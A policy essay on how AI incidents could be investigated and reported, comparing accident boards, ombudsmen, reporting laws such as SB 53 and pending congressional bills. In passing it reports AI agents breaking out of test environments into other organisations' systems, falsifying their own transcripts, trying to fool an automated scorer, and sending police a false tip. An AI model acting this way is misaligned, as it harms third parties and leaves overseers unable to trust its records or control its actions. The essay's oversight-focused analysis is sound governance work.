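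An organisation affected by an incident can check parts of a company's account, but it cannot see what happened inside the company. On 18 July, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police confirmed that their system had marked the tip as spam, which supports Anthropic's view that it did little damage. But they also said that the company had not discovered the tip until 28 September, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, in which a model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The department said that its systems were never compromised.

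Members of Congress had trouble finding that out too. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, they asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or its partner Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the security tests before 23 July. They had asked on 10 August, but Anthropic's reply did not address the question. They could only repeat it, because a letter creates no legal duty to answer.

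Two other METR projects at Anthropic, neither of them an incident inquiry, show how much publication terms can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's account of its own risks. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future.

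METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence. A company can grant that right without revealing any secrets, and readers need it to tell whether a report is missing something important.

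## Which designs suit AI incidents

In September 2026, soon after the outside inquiry at OpenAI, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, proposed a federal body that could investigate without a company's consent. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they modeled it on the NTSB. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. It would open a case only when a clear trigger applied and would have to limit its investigation to that incident.

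### The argument for an AI accident board

The case for copying accident boards has three premises:

- Accident boards make the industries they investigate safer.
- They can do so because certain conditions hold. Everyone can tell which events call for an investigation, the evidence survives, and investigators can test an explanation by repeating what happened. The lessons stay useful after the equipment has gone out of service. Enough experts work outside the companies, and secrecy does not hide too much from investigators or the public.
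- AI incidents meet these conditions.

Nobody has measured how much accident boards improve safety. The best support comes from single cases, such as the NTSB's finding about the Boeing 737's rudder. These cases are a reasonable basis for trying a similar board for AI, but not for predicting how many incidents it would prevent.

The list of conditions also omits a regulator with the power to act on the board's recommendations. An aviation board works alongside a regulator that can order airlines and manufacturers to make changes, but the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Mission Local notes. Unless Congress also gave an agency that power, publicity would be almost the only pressure on an AI developer to follow a recommendation.

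### Automated driving

For about a decade, the NTSB has investigated AI systems that drive cars. It has no duty to investigate road crashes and investigates only a small number of them.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators used the car's records to work out how its software had classified her. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. The human operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone.

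In November 2019 the board found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators had contributed. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of its software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, early enough to brake. Airlines cannot rerun a crash this exactly. But Uber ran the test itself and had an obvious interest in showing that it had fixed the problem.

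Persuading companies to change has been harder than finding causes. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The board then asked six carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to check more effectively that drivers were paying attention. Five replied, but Tesla still had not by February 2020, when the board met to consider another death involving Autopilot. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen its checks on drivers, after an investigation by the federal vehicle safety regulator, which can order recalls. Without such a regulator, an AI board might wait even longer for companies to make changes.

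In January 2026 the board opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis, which had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, without injuring anyone. The board therefore already investigates near misses by AI systems, at least on roads.

Road safety also shows why incident counts should be compared with the amount of use. A system with 20 crashes in ten million miles is safer than one with ten crashes in a million miles. In January 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) announced a bill that would require driverless-car firms to report the miles their vehicles travel. AI developers could likewise report how many tasks their agents performed, so that a rise in incidents caused by more use isn't mistaken for worse behaviour.

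### Choosing which AI incidents to investigate

A serious AI incident may cause no injuries and little visible damage, so it can be harder to recognise than an air crash. The breach of Hugging Face mattered mainly because of what similar agents might do later. A board that could act only after deaths or huge losses could not have investigated it.

Terms such as "deception" and "loss of control" are also poor triggers, because people often can't tell whether they apply until someone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that either should be enough to require a report, but that the law should not depend on them. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected or that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology. However, the developer decides what counts as unexpected, which weakens that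 trigger.

A better trigger would be an event that an outsider could confirm, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without the owner's permission. Nobody would have to show what the agent intended or how much damage it did. Such events might be very common, so the law could require reports of all of them but let the board investigate only a few.

### Evidence and repeatable tests

Investigators of AI incidents often start with better records than a flight recorder provides. A developer's logs can show each command an agent issued, along with its written reasoning. But some agents at OpenAI falsified parts of their own transcripts. Developers could reduce this risk by copying each record, as it is made, to storage that agents cannot alter. Investigators can also check the developer's records against the victim's logs.

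AI evidence is also easy to delete, and developers may delete it for ordinary reasons such as saving storage. The AI Kill Switch Act would mainly require developers to be able to shut down their systems, but it would also require them to preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). This requirement would need to cover the model itself. A developer could keep a sealed copy of a dangerous model for investigators to run on an isolated computer, instead of making the model unavailable to everyone, as OpenAI did after the breach.

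With the right copy of the AI system, investigators can change one thing at a time. They might run the same task a thousand times with the original instructions and a thousand times with an added warning against leaving the test environment. If the agents break out in 8% of the first set of runs and 1% of the second, the wording of the instructions evidently affects whether they break out. Accident boards rarely get evidence this strong about why a person acted as they did.

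Rare behaviour is much harder to rule out. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 runs, its rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases per million tasks, at the 95% confidence level. The test may also differ from the original event in ways that matter. In the Hugging Face breach, hundreds of agents influenced one another through shared messages, which a test might not reproduce. A model might also behave differently if it can tell that it is in a reconstruction.

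### Lessons, experts and secrets

An aircraft design may fly for decades, and a finding about its rudder can protect passengers for all that time. AI developers replace their models much faster, so a detailed explanation of one model's behaviour may be obsolete by the time investigators publish it. Findings about how companies work should last longer. Uber left the self-driving business in 2020, but other firms that test automated cars still need to make sure their human operators are watching the road.

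Lessons can also move quickly between AI companies. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. Anthropic then searched its own security tests and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, as MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* reported. Checking whether a supposedly closed test had reached the real internet revealed those incidents, even though they involved different models.

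Expertise outside the big developers is scarce, but METR and Redwood Research have shown that outsiders can analyse a complicated incident. The US government has its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte cited the breach as a reason to give CAISI more resources. A board could also get help from the developer's engineers, as the NTSB does under its party system, provided its own staff had enough skill to check their work.

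Accident boards already handle companies' trade secrets, but national security is harder. An exact description of how an AI agent escaped could help attackers until other companies have fixed the same weakness. The armed forces may also depend on the model involved, which gives the government its own reason to prefer a mild report. A board could delay publishing dangerous details and give the full report to members of Congress who are cleared to read it.

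An accident board suits events like the Hugging Face breach fairly well because something identifiable happened, the agents left records, and investigators could in principle repeat the task. It is a poor fit for harm that builds up across thousands of decisions, none of which looks like an accident.

### Harms better suited to an ombudsman or a human rights institution

When a computer wrongly denies a person money, that person needs someone to examine the case and put it right. In the Australian state of New South Wales, the agency that collects unpaid fines used an automated system to order banks to take money from debtors' accounts. Orders rose from fewer than 7,000 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. Some people, many of them living on welfare benefits, complained to the state's ombudsman that the orders had emptied their accounts.

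The agency changed the system to leave a minimum balance in each account, and later added a check by an official. The ombudsman also sought advice from outside barristers, which the federal Ombudsman had not done over Robodebt. The barristers advised that the law gave the decision to an official, who could not simply leave it to a machine. The ombudsman published this advice in 2021 with guidance for other agencies, so individual complaints led to a warning to the whole state government about automated decisions.

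An accident board would have had little to add, since the software apparently did what the agency intended, and the question was whether the agency was allowed to do that. But most ombudsmen can examine only public bodies, so many people have nowhere to complain when a private company's AI treats them unfairly.

Discrimination is often invisible in a single case, because a woman who never sees a job advertisement does not know that a man saw it. The campaign group Global Witness tested for this by placing advertisements for real jobs on Facebook in the Netherlands. Facebook's algorithm showed an advertisement for a receptionist's job almost entirely to women. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's NHRI, ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by sex.

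Under Dutch equal treatment law, the complainants had to produce facts that suggested discrimination, but they did not have to explain how the algorithm worked. Meta then had to show that it had not discriminated, and it failed. This rule helps a body that cannot compel a company to open its systems, because a company that withholds evidence risks losing the case. But the ruling is not binding, and many NHRIs have no authority over private firms.

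### What developers must report

Investigators can only choose among incidents they hear about. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

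The law defines four kinds of incident. According to Arnold and Llerena, three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Deception does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to produce it. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

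Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". The breach injured nobody, so it could have met the threshold only as a case of deception. Arnold and Llerena had concluded in July that the agents arguably deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to make them do so. They thought the hardest part would be showing that the breach had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

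Snow spoke 16 days before the outside researchers reported that agents had falsified records and tried to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Those findings make deception easier to show, though perhaps not the increased risk. The state therefore lacked the facts a proper report would have contained when it had to judge whether the law required one. Arnold and Llerena describe this as a general fault in the law, which makes reporting depend on information that reporting is supposed to produce.

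The office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reason to have some threshold, but it doesn't justify one that excludes an attack by an AI company's own agents on another firm. OpenAI seems to agree, as it has asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

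The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; major disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for initial reports, such as two days for major disruption of infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission can also demand documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

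OpenAI notified the EU about the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. The Commission may investigate, but the EU rules do not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

GovAI makes seven recommendations:

- Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
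- Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and use inside the company.
- Require an independent investigation when an incident or near miss is serious enough.
- Require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent that carried it out.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
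- Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

A recent federal bill shows why the recommendation about evaluations matters. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only of incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and only for systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not cover the incident its sponsors cited.

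Moran's earlier AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about models that try to evade human oversight, whether or not they cause harm, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

Tracing agents matters because victims may otherwise never learn who attacked them. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency, in June. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but, according to Australia's prime minister, told his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox. Victims should also be able to report incidents themselves. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems on 16 July,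 five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

The safe harbour, which would protect companies that report incidents, is the riskiest of GovAI's ideas. Without it, a company that searches its logs carefully finds more incidents and looks worse than one that never searches. But protection that is too broad would let a reckless developer escape penalties by reporting promptly. The safe harbour could cover the act of reporting, including any delay the company admits to, while still letting people sue over the harm itself.

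### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried an accident board for hacking. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in 2022. It had 15 members, some of whom worked full-time in the private sector, according to The Washington Times (2024). The rest were government officials. The chair was a senior DHS official and the deputy chair was Heather Adkins of Google, so the board could draw on expert knowledge, but some members had a strong interest in its findings.

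The Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel anyone to give it evidence. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) asked Congress to establish the board in law and keep it inside the department. DHS also wanted the board's members to have subpoena power. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing on the board's future. Congress did not pass the bill.

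The board published three reports:

- In July 2022 it reported on a flaw in Log4j, a piece of free software that many companies' systems contained.
- In August 2023 it reported on Lapsus$, a loosely organised group, some of them teenagers, that had broken into large technology firms.
- In April 2024 it reported on Chinese hackers who had read emails held by Microsoft, including those of the US commerce secretary.

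The Microsoft report was the strongest evidence of the board's independence from industry. In it, the board called the intrusion preventable and said Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Adkins, whose employer competes with Microsoft, stood aside from the review. The board's questions also led Microsoft to correct its public account. In September 2023 the company had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key. It later told the board it had no evidence for that explanation, but did not correct the public version until March 2024.

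Microsoft cooperated, perhaps because the federal government is one of its biggest customers. An AI company that sells little to the government might have refused to answer, and the board could only have noted the refusal in its report.

The board was less independent of the government. The order that created it required it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had got into several federal departments, but officials had it study the Log4j flaw instead. The change had a practical basis because the flaw was new and urgent, but the board never reviewed SolarWinds, a case in which the government's own defences had failed.

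On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board never finished its investigation of Chinese hackers who had broken into American telephone companies. A departmental memo was enough to end the investigation because no law protected the board or its members.

### Two bills in Congress

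Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act and the ROOT CAUSE Act would each create a new board. The table is based on descriptions by Johnson, ExecutiveGov and Infosecurity Magazine.

| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Introduced** | September 2026, in the Senate | 18 November 2026, in the House |
| **Sponsors** | Markey, a Democrat | Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat |
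| **Place in government** | An independent body that coordinates with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |
| **Members** | Five, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms for five years; no more than three from one party | Set by rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| **Cases** | Major cyber incidents, near misses and failures of government oversight | Major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI; a majority must vote to open each case |
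| **Evidence** | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information; no power to regulate or enforce |
| **Liability** | No finding of legal fault | No finding of civil or criminal liability |
| **Status** | Not passed | Not passed |

Both bills will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, in which Democrats will control the House.

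Markey's bill is stronger on paper because its board could demand evidence. The board would also run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. But the five-year terms may protect members very little from removal after *Trump v. Slaughter*, particularly if courts treat the power to subpoena companies as executive power. Both bills would at least give their boards a basis in law, which the Cyber Safety Review Board never had.

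Putting a board inside CISA creates a conflict of interest. CISA helps to defend federal civilian networks, so a board investigating an attack on one of them might have to criticise the agency that houses it. CISA is also short of staff. MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps* says it has lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025. The White House has proposed cutting its funding by about another $700 million, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. Under this pressure, CISA might well move the board's technical staff to more urgent work.

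The majority-vote requirement is rightly meant to stop one member from using the board against a company or political opponent, but it also lets a majority quietly block an awkward case. ExecutiveGov reports that the bill would require the board to publish its criteria for choosing cases. Congress could also require the board to publish its votes, with reasons, whenever it decides not to investigate an incident that meets those criteria.

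The breach that prompted much of this debate might not clearly qualify under Markey's bill. Johnson says the bill mainly targets AI-led attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face may be neither. The board could perhaps treat the breach as a near miss or evidence of a wider weakness. Both bills concern cybersecurity, so neither board would investigate a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice or an automated system that wrongly cut people's benefits.

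### Objections to a new board

California's attorney general and a Senate inquiry led by Josh Hawley, a Republican, are already investigating OpenAI over these incidents (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). A bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within a Commerce Department institute (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). If another investigator joined these three, the same engineers could have to answer the same questions four times.

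An attorney general looks for violations of the law, a Senate inquiry depends on the interest of whoever leads it, and Warner's proposed board would deal with testing before release. None of them has a lasting duty to explain the causes of AI incidents. Arnold and Llerena would give one expert agency priority so that investigations did not overlap. This could save companies time if other authorities agreed to use that agency's factual findings, though prosecutors would still need to do their own interviews.

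A board might leak company secrets or withhold too much from the public. Both concerns are reasonable, because the protections that reassure a developer also make the board harder to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far had final say over what outsiders could publish. Markey's bill would at least require public reports. Congress could also let the board publish over a company's objection, with a judge deciding disputes about trade secrets within a fixed time.

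Speed is a more serious problem, because an AI developer might release several new models during a typical NTSB investigation. But the NTSB can issue warnings before it finishes investigating, as it did with its urgent recommendations after the Washington collision. An AI board could likewise release its factual findings early and take longer to examine training methods and management, where hasty conclusions are more likely to be wrong.

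Companies also object to the work that new rules create. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53's author responded to opposition by dropping a requirement for independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Reporting need not take much work, however. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice while a company is still dealing with an incident, followed by a fuller account, and periodic reports for less urgent matters.

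A full investigation would cost much more than a report. The outside researchers at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing to read the agents' transcripts, which is about 3% of the Chemical Safety Board's $14 million budget. Congress could require the developer under investigation to supply the computing, as OpenAI did voluntarily. The board would then need its own way to check the results, because it would be using the company's machines, and perhaps the company's models, to judge the company.
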